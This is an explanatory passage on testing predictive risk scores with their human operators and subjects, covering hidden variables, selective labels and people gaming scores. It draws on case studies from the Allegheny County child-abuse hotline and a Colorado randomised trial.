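# Testing predictive systems together with the people who use them: hidden variables and gaming

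## What offline tests leave out

A predictive system estimates how likely an outcome is for a particular person, so that somebody can act on the estimate. Courts use such systems to gauge whether a defendant will return for trial, hospitals to spot patients developing sepsis, universities to find students who may drop out, and lenders to judge who will repay. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of the US population lives in places where risk scores inform judges' decisions about release before trial. The software rarely acts alone in these settings. An operator (the judge, nurse or caseworker) reads the output and makes or influences the decision, which affects a decision subject (the defendant, patient or applicant).

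Developers mostly test the model without either of them. They compute its quality on stored data, with no person using the model or reacting to it, and a measure of this kind is an offline metric. Human-in-the-loop evaluation, in the sense used here, tests the combined performance of the model and the people who use it or whom it judges. (Elsewhere the phrase often means people grading a model's outputs, which is a different exercise.)

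A good offline score is little guarantee that a system will work in practice. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool for recommending job programmes to the unemployed, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. They also cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely deployed hospital warning system. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all hospital patients. No test on stored data would have shown that the caseworkers would ignore their tool, though a better one might have caught the sepsis model's failure.

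### How developers test a model

An offline test uses a file of past cases. Each case has inputs X, such as age, prior arrests or blood pressure, and a recorded outcome Y. Developers fit the model on some of the cases and hold out the rest, then compare its predictions for the held-out cases with the recorded outcomes. Because fitting did not use these cases, accurate predictions on them are evidence that the model learned a real pattern rather than memorised the answers.

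This comparison yields several measures. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the prediction matches the outcome, after developers choose a cut-off that turns scores into yes or no. Discrimination is the model's ability to rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. A model is calibrated if the outcome occurs in 30% of the cases it scores at 30%, and likewise for every other score, so that P(Y = 1 | score = s) = s. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) puts discrimination, calibration and clinical utility ahead of other measures. It notes that researchers report calibration less often than discrimination, although poor calibration leads doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

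*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of prediction models in joint-replacement surgery, also describes four grades of calibration. At the lowest grade, the average predicted risk equals the average observed rate. The next requires a plot of outcomes against predictions to have the right intercept and slope. Moderate calibration requires the right event rate at each predicted risk, as in the definition above. Strong calibration requires the right event rate for every combination of inputs, but even this covers only inputs that somebody recorded.

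### A thousand cases with one score

Suppose a model gives 1,000 people the same score, a 30% risk of a bad outcome. Two hundred of them have a trait that is missing from the model's inputs, and their true risk is 90%. The other 800 have a true risk of 15%. An operator who meets these people in person, and sometimes notices the trait, flags 200 of them as high-risk, of whom 160 have the trait.

| Cases scored at 30% | Number | Bad outcomes | Rate |
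|---|---|---|---|
| With the hidden trait | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| Without it | 800 | 120 | 15% |
| All | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Operator flags | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| Operator does not flag | 800 | 150 | about 19% |

The model is perfectly calibrated at this score because the 180 and 120 bad outcomes add up to 300 in 1,000 cases, or 30%. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not reveal the trait. Each case yields a single yes or no, so this mixture of 90% and 15% risks produces the same data as a uniform risk of 30%.

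Counting overrides, the decisions in which an operator departs from the model's recommendation, does not help either. If the model recommends no action at a score of 30%, this operator overrides it one time in five, but a manager who knew only that rate could not tell whether the overrides reflected insight or whim. Comparing the operator's choices with the outcomes of people who had the same score reveals the trait. Two hundred of those people drawn at random would have included about 60 bad outcomes, while the operator's list of 200 included 150. The scores must be equal because an operator who merely flagged people with higher scores would also seem good at picking bad outcomes, while adding nothing to the model.

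Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, turned this comparison into a statistical test. Their null hypothesis is that the expert's decision adds no information about the outcome Y beyond what the inputs X provide. To test it, they pair cases with identical or nearly identical inputs, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions within each pair, and repeat this many times. If the shuffled decisions rarely predict Y as well as the real ones, the expert was probably using information not in X.

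The test was applied to 3,617 patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three US hospitals. The physicians' admission decisions were compared with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score that combines nine inputs such as pulse and haemoglobin. On a simple comparison, the physicians were less accurate. They admitted 86% of the patients, though only about 42% of all patients went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return after discharge. Admitting everyone with a score above 2 would have been right in 66% of cases, compared with 55% for the physicians, and would still have admitted 97% of the patients who needed admission, compared with 99% for the physicians.

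The paired test still favoured the physicians. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the physicians had admitted one patient and discharged the other in 44 pairs where only one of the two had an adverse outcome. In 42 of those 44, they had admitted the patient who had the adverse outcome, compared with about 22 expected by chance. So an expert can be less accurate than a score and still have information the score lacks. That information may include whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Blood thinner use is not among the nine inputs and may be missing from the patient's record, but a physician can ask about it.

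The result is weakened because the test doesn't account for decisions that change outcomes. Admission gives patients access to specialists, whose urgent treatment counts as one of the adverse outcomes. Alur and colleagues reply that a different doctor decides on that treatment and that the data include discharged patients who came back. These points greatly reduce the problem but don't fully remove it.

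The problem is worse when the operator's whole purpose is to change the outcome. Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025), in *Discretion in the Loop*, adapted the test to college advisers at Georgia State University, who used an early-warning system and logged 5,269 meetings with students. For five kinds of advice, the advisers' choices still tracked students' later results after accounting for the information available to an algorithm. The researchers estimate that two in three of the advisers' interventions plausibly drew on context no algorithm had. The advisers' written comments suggest that this context was personal circumstances, money trouble and career plans. A link between advisers' choices and students' results is necessary for expertise, but the researchers also prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an adviser targeted help expertly.

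### When extra knowledge changes nothing

Evidence that operators know more than the model also doesn't establish that their knowledge is useful. Shah, Mandal and Azhar argue in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (2026) that information is useful only if it moves the estimate past the point where a different action becomes best. They propose measuring "boundary regret", the expected loss from keeping the model's recommended action after hearing what the human has noticed.

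Suppose that in the thousand cases a missed bad outcome and a false alarm are equally bad, so the right policy is to act whenever risk exceeds 50%. With the model alone, nobody acts, and 700 of the 1,000 decisions are right. When the operator flags a case, the estimated risk rises to 75%, so acting is right three quarters of the time and not acting is right a quarter of the time, a difference of 0.5. The operator flags a fifth of cases and so adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 correct decisions per case, or 100 in all, which brings the total to 800.

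If a missed bad outcome is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the risk threshold for acting drops to 10%. The institution should then act on everybody, because even the unflagged cases carry a risk of about 19%. The operator knows as much as before, but that knowledge can't improve this decision.

Shah and colleagues found the same effect with five radiologists, 500 chest X-rays and an image classifier. When the decision threshold was one half, a radiologist's reading tended to improve the decision in the same cases where it improved the prediction, for all 25 combinations of reader and condition. When the threshold was five sixths, the readings had no decision value for 18 of the 25 combinations. An evaluator who finds hidden knowledge therefore still has to ask what the institution would do differently with it.

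### Unmeasured and unmeasurable variables

Blood-thinning medication is an unmeasured variable. It affects the outcome and a hospital could record it, but it is not among the model's inputs. Once someone has identified the factor, developers can in principle fix the problem simply by adding a column to the data and refitting the model.

An unmeasurable variable matters to the decision but can be measured only through stand-ins. Examples are creditworthiness, a patient's medical need and a candidate's future performance in a job. A defendant's demeanour is hard to classify as either unmeasurable or merely unrecorded. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) uses it as an example of something missing from court data that may influence both the judge's decision and the outcome, since defendants who seem responsible may be more likely to be released and more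 likely to turn up for trial. A court could ask judges to rate demeanour from one to five, but the ratings would record how responsible a defendant seemed, which is a stand-in for how responsible the defendant was.

The difficulty applies to outcomes as well as inputs, and it is more serious for outcomes. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the recorded outcome Y from the outcome Y* that decision-makers care about. A model might predict re-arrest when the court cares about reoffending, or a supervisor's review when the employer cares about performance. Using such a model requires an assumption about how Y relates to Y*, often one that nobody has written down. Held-out data can show how well the model predicts Y, but they can't be used to check this assumption because they don't include Y*.

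The best-known failure comes from health care. Liu and colleagues describe a widely deployed algorithm for enrolling patients in a care programme that used health-care costs as a proxy for health needs. The algorithm appeared well calibrated across racial groups when measured against costs. But Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with the same needs, because they faced barriers to getting care. When researchers measured need more directly, they found large racial disparities in the predictions.

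Guerdan and colleagues suggest partial checks. Developers can test a model trained on one proxy outcome against several others, or ask which concerns would remain even if the model predicted its proxy perfectly. They also found that in 66 of 72 experiments on people making decisions with predictive models, researchers assumed that the recorded outcome was the one that mattered, that the human and the model had the same information, and that decisions did not affect outcomes. Such experiments cannot show what a human knows that a model does not, because their design rules out that difference.

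### Outcomes that never happen

The comparison in the thousand cases required an outcome for everybody, which institutions often lack. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. The company could look up repayment for loans that the officers had approved and the model would have refused, but it had no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have approved. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

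Suppose the thousand cases are loan applicants, the bad outcome is default, and the officers refuse the 200 applicants they flag. The company's files now hold 800 loans and 150 defaults. A model trained on those files would score such applicants at about 19% and would pass a calibration test on held-out loans, even though the true default rate among all applicants is 30%. The company wanted estimates for all applicants, but as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, a model trained this way estimates the outcome only for the kind of people whom human decision-makers have approved.

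If the company dropped the officers and lent to all 1,000, the default rate could be anywhere from 15% to 35%, because the files show 150 defaults and 200 outcomes are unknown. D'Amour shows that the width of such a range depends on the share of applicants whom the humans refused and the model would accept.

If the officers had relied only on recorded inputs, an analyst could narrow the range by assuming that refused applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with the same inputs. That assumption fails because the officers also used the hidden trait. Approved applicants default at 19%, while refused ones would have defaulted at 75%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges instead of single estimates for cases where the decision-maker has such extra information. Operators are worth studying because of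 this private knowledge, but it also makes their decisions hard to evaluate from existing records. One partial solution is the contraction method, which uses differences in leniency between decision-makers.

### People who respond to the score

Decision subjects often change their behavior in response to a model, which the discussion so far has left out. Podimata (2025), in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, gives the example of students who switch schools to raise their class rank before applying to college. Their rank rises, but they are no better prepared. This is gaming, which means changing a model's inputs to get a better result without changing the quality the model is meant to predict. A student who studies harder also raises the inputs but becomes a stronger candidate by doing so, which is called improvement.

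*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) draws a causal distinction between gaming, which changes the prediction but not the true outcome, and improvement, which changes both. Suppose an employer's model favours programmers who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. The employer gets better programmers if this work builds skill, but if skilled people just tend to do more of it, the employer gets the same programmers with longer records. The stored data can look identical in both cases, because skill and contributions go together in each. The paper proves that designing a rule that reliably rewards improvement is as hard as working out which inputs cause the outcome.

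Honest adaptation is hard to classify as either gaming or improvement. A programmer who adds old projects that she had forgotten to list has not become more skilled, so on a strict causal reading she has gamed the model. Yet its prediction about her is now closer to the truth. The same goes for a borrower who corrects a mistake in his credit file. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that "gaming" often carries a moral judgement, usually made from the standpoint of whoever runs the system, and they cite work arguing that people can have a legitimate interest in controlling how a rule treats them. In practice, honest adaptation differs from gaming because it makes the inputs describe the person more accurately rather than less.

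The general principle is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its familiar wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning* (Malik, 2020) applies the law to prediction in general. Malik argues that machine-learning models work by correlation, so their inputs are proxies for the thing of interest, and people can game any proxy. He thinks people will almost certainly do so when something is at stake.

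The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has objected that a system open to gaming was probably badly designed, and that the steps that raise a well-designed credit score would also make the borrower more creditworthy. Malik answers that nobody can observe creditworthiness directly, so lenders will always need proxies. Repayment also depends heavily on circumstances outside the borrower's control, so lenders have reason to prefer correlations to causes. Malik is right that gaming is possible even in a well-designed system, but this doesn't establish how often it happens. People seldom know the full rule, as Podimata points out, and changing their inputs takes effort, which researchers have measured in a field experiment in Kenya.

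An offline test misses all of this because the held-out cases come from the same file as the training cases, and the people in that file acted before the new model gave them any reason to act differently. How people respond after launch can also be useful to the developers. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who learns which inputs affect the outcome by watching what happens when people change them.

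### Three signs in the records

Anyone with access to the records of a working system can look for three signs that an offline test has missed something.

- Overrides do better than chance. The fair comparison is with random picks at the same score, as with the operator's 75% against 30%. It misleads if the override itself changes the outcome, or if the outcome goes unrecorded whenever the operator intervenes.
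- Outcomes differ at equal scores. If people scored at 30% turn out badly 40% of the time at one clinic and 20% at another, some factor that varies between the clinics is probably missing from the inputs. The clinics may also just record outcomes differently, which an evaluator should rule out first.
- Inputs shift once people know that a model scores them. The evidence is a change in the inputs after launch, or a gap between people who know the rule and people who do not. A shift alone does not separate gaming from improvement or honest adaptation. For that, the evaluator has to follow the same people long enough to learn whether their outcomes changed along with their scores.

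## The wrong risk scores at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County

When an operator acts in line with a score, an evaluator usually can't tell whether the operator followed the score or reached the same view independently. A software fault at a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers separate the two. After the county launched a risk-scoring tool in August 2016, the fault caused it to show call workers wrong scores, and researchers later compared the workers' decisions with the correct scores.

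### How the tool scores a call

People call the hotline to report suspected abuse or neglect. A hotline worker decides whether to screen the case in, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. The worker can use what the caller says and the county's records about the children and adults involved, which include earlier contact with child welfare, criminal history and demographic details. The records hold hundreds of items, and workers struggle to use them systematically. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool condenses the records into one number.

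*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the tool calculates the risk score. It uses two models fitted to calls from April 2010 to July 2014. For each child, one model estimates the probability that the authorities will place the child outside the home, and the other estimates the probability that someone will call about the child again. The tool converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering a twentieth of the distribution. The worker sees only the highest score across both models and all the children on the call. For example, if a call about one child produces scores of 15 for a repeat call and 17 for placement, the worker sees 17.

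If any child has a placement score of 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker can still screen it out with a supervisor's approval. Neither model has access to the conversation with the caller, so anything the caller reveals that is not already in the records is unmeasured, like the blood-thinning medication that the bleeding score left out.

### Two scores for the same case

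The scores were wrong because some of the database queries that fed the models returned 0 when the true value was something else. A family with a history of child-welfare investigations could therefore appear to have none. After the county discovered and disclosed the fault, researchers could compare the score workers had seen (the shown score) with the score recalculated from the correct inputs (the assessed score). A few mismatches had a more ordinary cause, such as the county later naming a different person as the suspected perpetrator.

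Most errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But even a small error near the cut-off could add or remove the mandatory label. In a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) counted the mismatches in 10,946 calls after the launch. The shown score was too low in 53% of calls, too high in 24% and right in 22%. The label should have appeared on 2,849 calls but was missing from 1,958 of them, more than two thirds. It appeared wrongly on only 41.

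This made the fault an unplanned experiment. If workers simply followed the shown score, the chance of a screen-in would depend on that score alone, so P(screen-in | shown score = s, assessed score = t) would be the same for every t. If workers also used other information, they would treat cases with the same shown score differently when the underlying risks differed. Deliberately running this experiment would have been unethical, because it would have meant giving workers false information about children who might be in danger.

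### What the call workers did

The 2020 study covers calls up to December 2017. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed calls without a score, calls that the law requires the county to investigate (such as those alleging sexual abuse) and calls about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals (the county's term for the case attached to a call) in which a worker could choose whether to investigate.

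The researchers first checked whether workers used the tool, since a wrong score can't mislead someone who ignores it. The share of referrals that workers screened in stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. But among referrals whose assessed score warranted the mandatory label, the share screened in rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards. In the later version of the study, the researchers found no similar shift between 2015 and the first months of 2016, which makes it less likely that the change began before the tool arrived.

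However, the workers did not follow the shown score blindly. Among referrals with a shown score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label but its shown placement score was more than 12 points too low, they were as likely to order an investigation as when the label appeared correctly.

The investigations supported these choices. Among the cases with a shown score of 11 to 15 that workers sent for investigation, the social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others. So out of every 100 underestimated cases, workers sent almost 60 for investigation and about 30 ended in services. Out of every 100 others, they sent about 30, and four or five ended in services. The higher acceptance rate is unlikely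 to be the result of workers sending only the most obvious underestimated cases, since they sent a larger share of these cases than of the others.

### What the workers were catching

The model was receiving zeros for some inputs, while the workers could open the county's data system and read the correct values. Those values were already among the model's intended inputs, so much of what the workers caught was a miscalculation that a routine check of the live inputs against the source records could also have caught. The study is good evidence that people with access to the raw data can protect a system against a technical failure, but weaker evidence that the workers supplied a variable missing from the model's design.

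The caller's account was such a variable, and workers may well have relied on it, but comparing shown and assessed scores can't separate the effect of what they heard from the effect of what they read. A cleaner test would use only the 2,458 calls with correct scores, where there was no miscalculation to catch, and check whether workers' decisions still tracked the children's later outcomes among calls with the same score. Selective labels complicate this test, because screened-out calls have no investigation result. Repeat calls could partly substitute for those results, since people can call again about a child the county did not investigate, but an investigation may itself affect whether people call again.

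The errors were also not random. A query that wrongly returns 0 does not affect a family whose true value is 0, so the fault presumably affected families with longer records most. Fogliato and colleagues trained two models to predict the size of the error from the case data, and both did substantially better than guessing. Neither the researchers nor the county could reproduce the fault, so they could not calculate how it would have affected calls from before the launch.

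To deal with this, the researchers compared cases with the same assessed score, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. The odds of a screen-in (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) were about 1.7 times as high for underestimated cases as for correctly scored ones, whereas they would have been equal if workers had only undone the miscalculation. Once screened in, the underestimated cases also had about 2.8 times the odds of ending in services or a reopened investigation. This is the best hint in the data that workers noticed risk that even the correct score would have missed. But they may have noticed it in the records, which hold more detail than the score can convey.

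These results are only as trustworthy as the outcome measure, which is a social worker's decision whether to accept a family for services. That decision is partly a judgement about risk, made within the same system and possibly from the same records. If call workers and social workers shared a mistaken belief about which families are dangerous, their decisions would agree and the call workers would look more perceptive than they were. Because of selective labels, the measure also can't be used to count how many children in screened-out cases needed help.

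The workers' experience also limits how far the finding extends. Many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the raw records without a score. Someone hired after August 2016 might never build that skill, and the researchers leave open whether newer staff would have caught the same errors. The design of the screen may also have mattered, since it showed a score with no explanation and none of the inputs. Listing the inputs might have exposed the zeros, or it might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the original records.

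### Trusting the tool too much or too little

Operators can rely on a model too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when available information indicates that it is wrong. It leads to errors of omission, in which the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which the person acts on a mistaken flag. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to disregard a tool after seeing it make mistakes, even when its advice would help.

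De-Arteaga and colleagues note that researchers have mostly studied automation bias and aversion in different kinds of work. Studies of automation bias tend to involve aircraft cockpits and medical diagnosis, where someone could in principle find the right answer at the time. Aversion research has focused on forecasts of human behaviour, where even a good model will often be wrong. Time pressure and complicated tasks seem to encourage over-reliance, while being accountable for decisions reduces it. People become more averse to a tool when they see it repeat a mistake, and less averse when they have some control over its output.

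The evidence that hotline workers avoided errors of omission is strong, because they often investigated cases with misleadingly low scores. The evidence that they avoided errors of commission is weaker. The 2020 study reports that workers screened in 66% of all cases labeled mandatory and 57% of those labeled mandatory by mistake. It cites the difference as a sign that workers could spot a false label.

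That comparison doesn't settle whether the false label influenced workers. A rate of 57% is well above the overall rate of about 45%, so the label may have made workers more likely to investigate. To find out, we would need to know how often they would have screened in the same cases without it. The number of cases is also very small. If the 57% came from roughly the 41 cases counted in the later version, its margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, which easily includes 66%.

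The later regression gives some evidence of automation bias. Fogliato and colleagues estimate that a false label, together with the inflated score that usually came with it, multiplied the odds of a screen-in by about 2.4. Investigations of these cases were also less likely to end in services or a reopened case. Neither result met the study's significance threshold of 0.01, and the researchers describe them only as a hint. Still, workers need a supervisor's approval to override a label, which gives them a reason to go along with it even when they have doubts, so a false label may be harder to resist than a false score.

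The Allegheny data cover only the tool's first 17 months, ending in December 2017, so they do not show how the county's staff use it in 2026. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) provides more recent evidence on child-welfare staff from verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm put too much weight on history and particular risk factors and did not account for context. They seldom changed a decision to match the score, though they did not object to such tools in principle.

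The caseworkers' complaint about context is the argument an evaluator would make for unmeasured variables. But the transcripts record how caseworkers justified their disagreements, and they can give that justification whether or not the context improved the decision. Two later randomised trials of similar tools provide stronger evidence about the effect on children.

### Race and poverty

Discretion can also allow prejudice, and Fogliato and colleagues tested whether workers overrode the tool differently for different families. They compared the workers' screen-in rates before and after the launch with those from a simulation in which the tool made every decision alone. The simulation screened in the calls with the highest shown scores until its overall rate matched the workers' rate. Here, a poorer neighbourhood is one where at least 20% of households live below the poverty level.

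| Share of calls screened in | Before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhoods | 61% | 57% | 54% |

The racial gap was nine percentage points both before and after the launch, and it would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. The gap between neighbourhoods was one point for workers with the tool and 11 for the tool alone. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that human involvement kept disparities smaller than they would have been under full automation.

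At the same assessed score, the odds of a screen-in were about one and a half times as high for calls involving a Black child, and the launch did not change this. The narrower overall gap therefore doesn't show that workers corrected the score in favour of Black families. It was narrower than in the simulation because workers relied on much else besides the score, while the simulated tool used only the score. The simulation also used the scores workers were shown, including the faulty ones, so it doesn't show how a correctly working tool would have behaved. Nor can the records establish whether the smaller gap was more accurate, because they don't contain how many children in each group were really at risk.

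### Why an expert and a model disagree

Even with correct inputs, an override can have several causes. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2021) sorts them into human error, information that the model does not observe, and a wrong target, as when the health-care algorithm predicted costs instead of needs. The study treats the hotline model's target as out-of-home placement, while workers want to find any child at risk. Many such children need help but don't need to leave home, so a worker can be right to investigate a case even when the model correctly predicts that placement is unlikely.

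Their method adds a second model, which predicts the worker's decision from the same records that the first model uses to predict the outcome. If workers base a decision on something they heard during the call, they will often decide differently on two cases with identical records, and the second model's predictions will be uncertain. If the second model can predict their decision with near certainty, they probably aren't relying on information from outside the records. The pattern of disagreement between the two models then narrows down the possible causes.

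| Model of the workers' decisions | Model of the outcome | Possible explanation, if the workers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain they will screen in | Low risk | The model has the wrong target |
| Unsure what they will do | Confident prediction | Workers use information outside the records |
| Almost certain they will screen out | Any prediction | Unknown, since nobody observed outcomes for such cases |

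Human error could explain any row of the table. Workers who almost always investigate a certain kind of family may understand a danger that the placement records don't capture, or they may all share the same prejudice. Unpredictable decisions could come from careful listening or from carelessness. According to the 2021 study, observational data alone can't distinguish these explanations, so the method can only suggest where to look. The method also assumes that the model received the intended inputs. An evaluator should therefore recompute the score from the source records, as the researchers did at the hotline, before attributing an override to workers' unrecorded knowledge.

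The researchers also used agreement among workers to improve the model itself. Only one worker decides each call, so they couldn't compare several opinions on the same case. Instead, they looked for cases where the second model predicted the decision with at least 95% confidence. But workers take different shifts and get different kinds of calls, so apparent agreement might come from one person's habits. The researchers therefore estimated how much each prediction would change if one worker's past decisions counted slightly more, and discarded cases where a few workers had too much influence. They then trained a new model on the workers' decisions in the remaining cases and on recorded outcomes in all the others.

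They tested this on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from 2010 to 2014, before the county had any predictive tool. The training outcome was placement within 730 days. To check the models, they held back whether the investigator substantiated the allegation and whether the family was offered services. A model trained on workers' decisions was much better than the placement model at predicting these two outcomes, but much worse at predicting placement. The combined model predicted the two outcomes considerably better than the placement model did, and predicted placement about as well.

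At least part of the disagreement at the hotline arose because workers were looking for a wider range of harm than the placement model was built to predict. Some of that harm was predictable from records the county already held. Like the study of the fault, this evidence relies on outcomes that depend on staff judgement, in this case substantiation and services. The method also can't capture what workers learn from callers, because it uses workers' decisions only where the records already predict those decisions. If nearly all workers share a bias, the combined model will learn it.

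### Telling people what the model cannot see

Operators need to know what a model lacks if they are supposed to add it. In interviews, many child-abuse hotline workers were unsure which information the model had. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes an online experiment that tested whether a simple reminder would help.

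The researchers recruited 664 adults in the United States to predict house prices with a model's help. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and the model's price estimate. The model lacked three of those facts (the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating and a rating of the house's materials and finish), which cut its accuracy from about 81% to 70%. Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the true price after each guess, and then priced 12 more without feedback. The researchers chose the houses so that the missing facts would raise the estimate for half of them and lower it for the other half, which stopped people from succeeding by always guessing above the model.

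The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. A control group got no prompt. A second group read a notice at the start listing three facts the model did not have. The third group read the same notice and then saw the three facts highlighted for every house, with a reminder that the model did not have them.

On average, participants in all three groups guessed closer to the true price than the model did, by $17,466 in the control group, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with constant reminders. Neither kind of prompt produced a statistically significant overall improvement over the control group. Constant reminders did change how participants with more experience of browsing homes for sale reached their answers. Their guesses matched a combination of the model's estimate and the three missing facts much more closely. Without constant reminders, some experienced participants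 dismissed the model altogether, and one who had seen the single notice gave the missing information as a reason.

The single notice made less experienced participants slightly less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it may have reduced their trust in the model without teaching them how to correct it, which would be a mild case of algorithm aversion. The constant reminders seem to have prevented this, perhaps because they directed people's doubts to specific facts.

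The task may have been too easy for reminders to matter much. Participants had only eight facts to read and got immediate feedback during practice, so most worked out the useful facts by themselves, and 80% of participants' written comments mentioned at least one fact that the model lacked. A reminder could be more useful at a hotline, where call workers face hundreds of items and seldom learn quickly whether a decision was right. It could also do more harm there, because call workers have to interpret a caller's tone and account, whereas the experiment listed the missing facts clearly in a table. Prompting workers to rely more on their impressions of a caller could strengthen their biases along with any real insight.

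## Two randomised trials of risk scores in child protection

The Allegheny records show what call workers decided, but not whether giving them a score made children safer. Answering that requires a comparison with similar children whose cases the county handled without a score. Two trials made this comparison by randomising whether staff saw a score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports on a large Colorado county, and *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on Northampton County, Pennsylvania. The results of both trials favour the score, but staff in the two counties responded to it very differently.

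### How the Colorado trial worked

In the Colorado county, a team of about five social workers meets on weekday mornings to go through new reports of abuse or neglect. The team hears each report read aloud, looks up the family's records and talks until everyone agrees on what to do. It sends an investigator to about 30% of families.

The tool gives each child a score from 1 to 20 for the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. That chance is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. Most of the tool's predictive power comes from the household's past contact with child welfare. The tool does not use the new allegation, because its text never reaches the state servers that calculate the score. Teams could already look up nearly everything the tool used, so the score mainly summarised what they had, and they knew which information it lacked.

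The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported during the trial, the system randomly assigned it to have scores or not, and the household kept that status in any later report. Teams didn't have to consult the tool, but they recorded a score in their notes in 73% of the cases where one was available. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children from 2,832 reports. They compared all the children in households assigned to have scores with all those in households that were not, whether or not the team looked at the score.

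Software errors disrupted the randomisation. In the first months, one error overwrote some families' assignments, and the researchers dropped 238 children as a result. The repair in March 2021 caused two new problems. When siblings had conflicting assignments, the system moved them all into the group with scores, which took 80 children out of the control group. It also began assigning children without a listed mother one at a time, so three such siblings had a one-in-eight chance of all being in the control group, instead of one in two. Adjusting for the number of siblings deals with this second problem, and the two groups look alike on characteristics recorded before the trial. The switch of 80 children is harder to correct for, and it matters because the main result is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

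### Hospital visits as a measure of harm

The Allegheny studies had to judge call workers' decisions by what other child-welfare staff later decided. Grimon and Mills instead linked the children to records from hospitals across the state. The agency didn't write these records or decide who appeared in them, and they cover children whose families it never investigated.

The researchers counted six kinds of visit that earlier research links to maltreatment: high-priority admissions, injuries, emergency visits that better care could have prevented, exposure to drugs or alcohol, intentional injuries, and diagnoses of maltreatment. They put the counts on a common scale and averaged them into a harm index. They excluded the first 30 days after each report because an investigation can lead to a medical examination.

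Children in the group with scores had a harm index 0.05 standard deviations lower than children in the control group (p = 0.046). For comparison, children whom the county removed from home during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than the others. Injury admissions fell by 21%, from about 166 per 1,000 children to about 132, but this result on its own is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.068). At least one earlier draft of the paper included 544 children whose cases went to overflow teams that did not use the tool, so its estimates come from a different sample.

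All six kinds of visit became less common, which is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one odd category. The total number of hospital visits hardly changed, so families do not seem to have avoided hospitals for fear of being reported. But the researchers had registered only the six outcomes in advance, without a rule for combining them. Other ways of combining them give p-values between 0.045 and 0.10. If the 80 children who switched groups had all stayed out of hospital, the estimated effect would shrink to 0.041 (p = 0.101).

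The largest effect was among the children with the most hospital visits. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index was 60% lower with the tool (p = 0.004). The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it is based on about 20 children. The result is still important if it holds up, because most of the children whom doctors diagnosed as maltreated were in the worst 1%.

An evaluator with the agency's records but not the hospital records would probably have concluded that the tool did nothing. It had no detectable effect on whether someone reported a child again or on removals, though removals were too rare for the trial to measure this effect well. New reports from the police fell by 12.5% and those from educators rose by 7.6%, but chance could easily explain both changes. How often people report a child depends partly on who sees the child, so a count of reports is a noisy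 measure of safety.

### Which children the teams investigated

With or without the tool, teams investigated about 30% of families, and this share was nearly the same at every score. This rules out the most obvious explanation, that teams investigated more families or sent investigators to the children with the highest scores.

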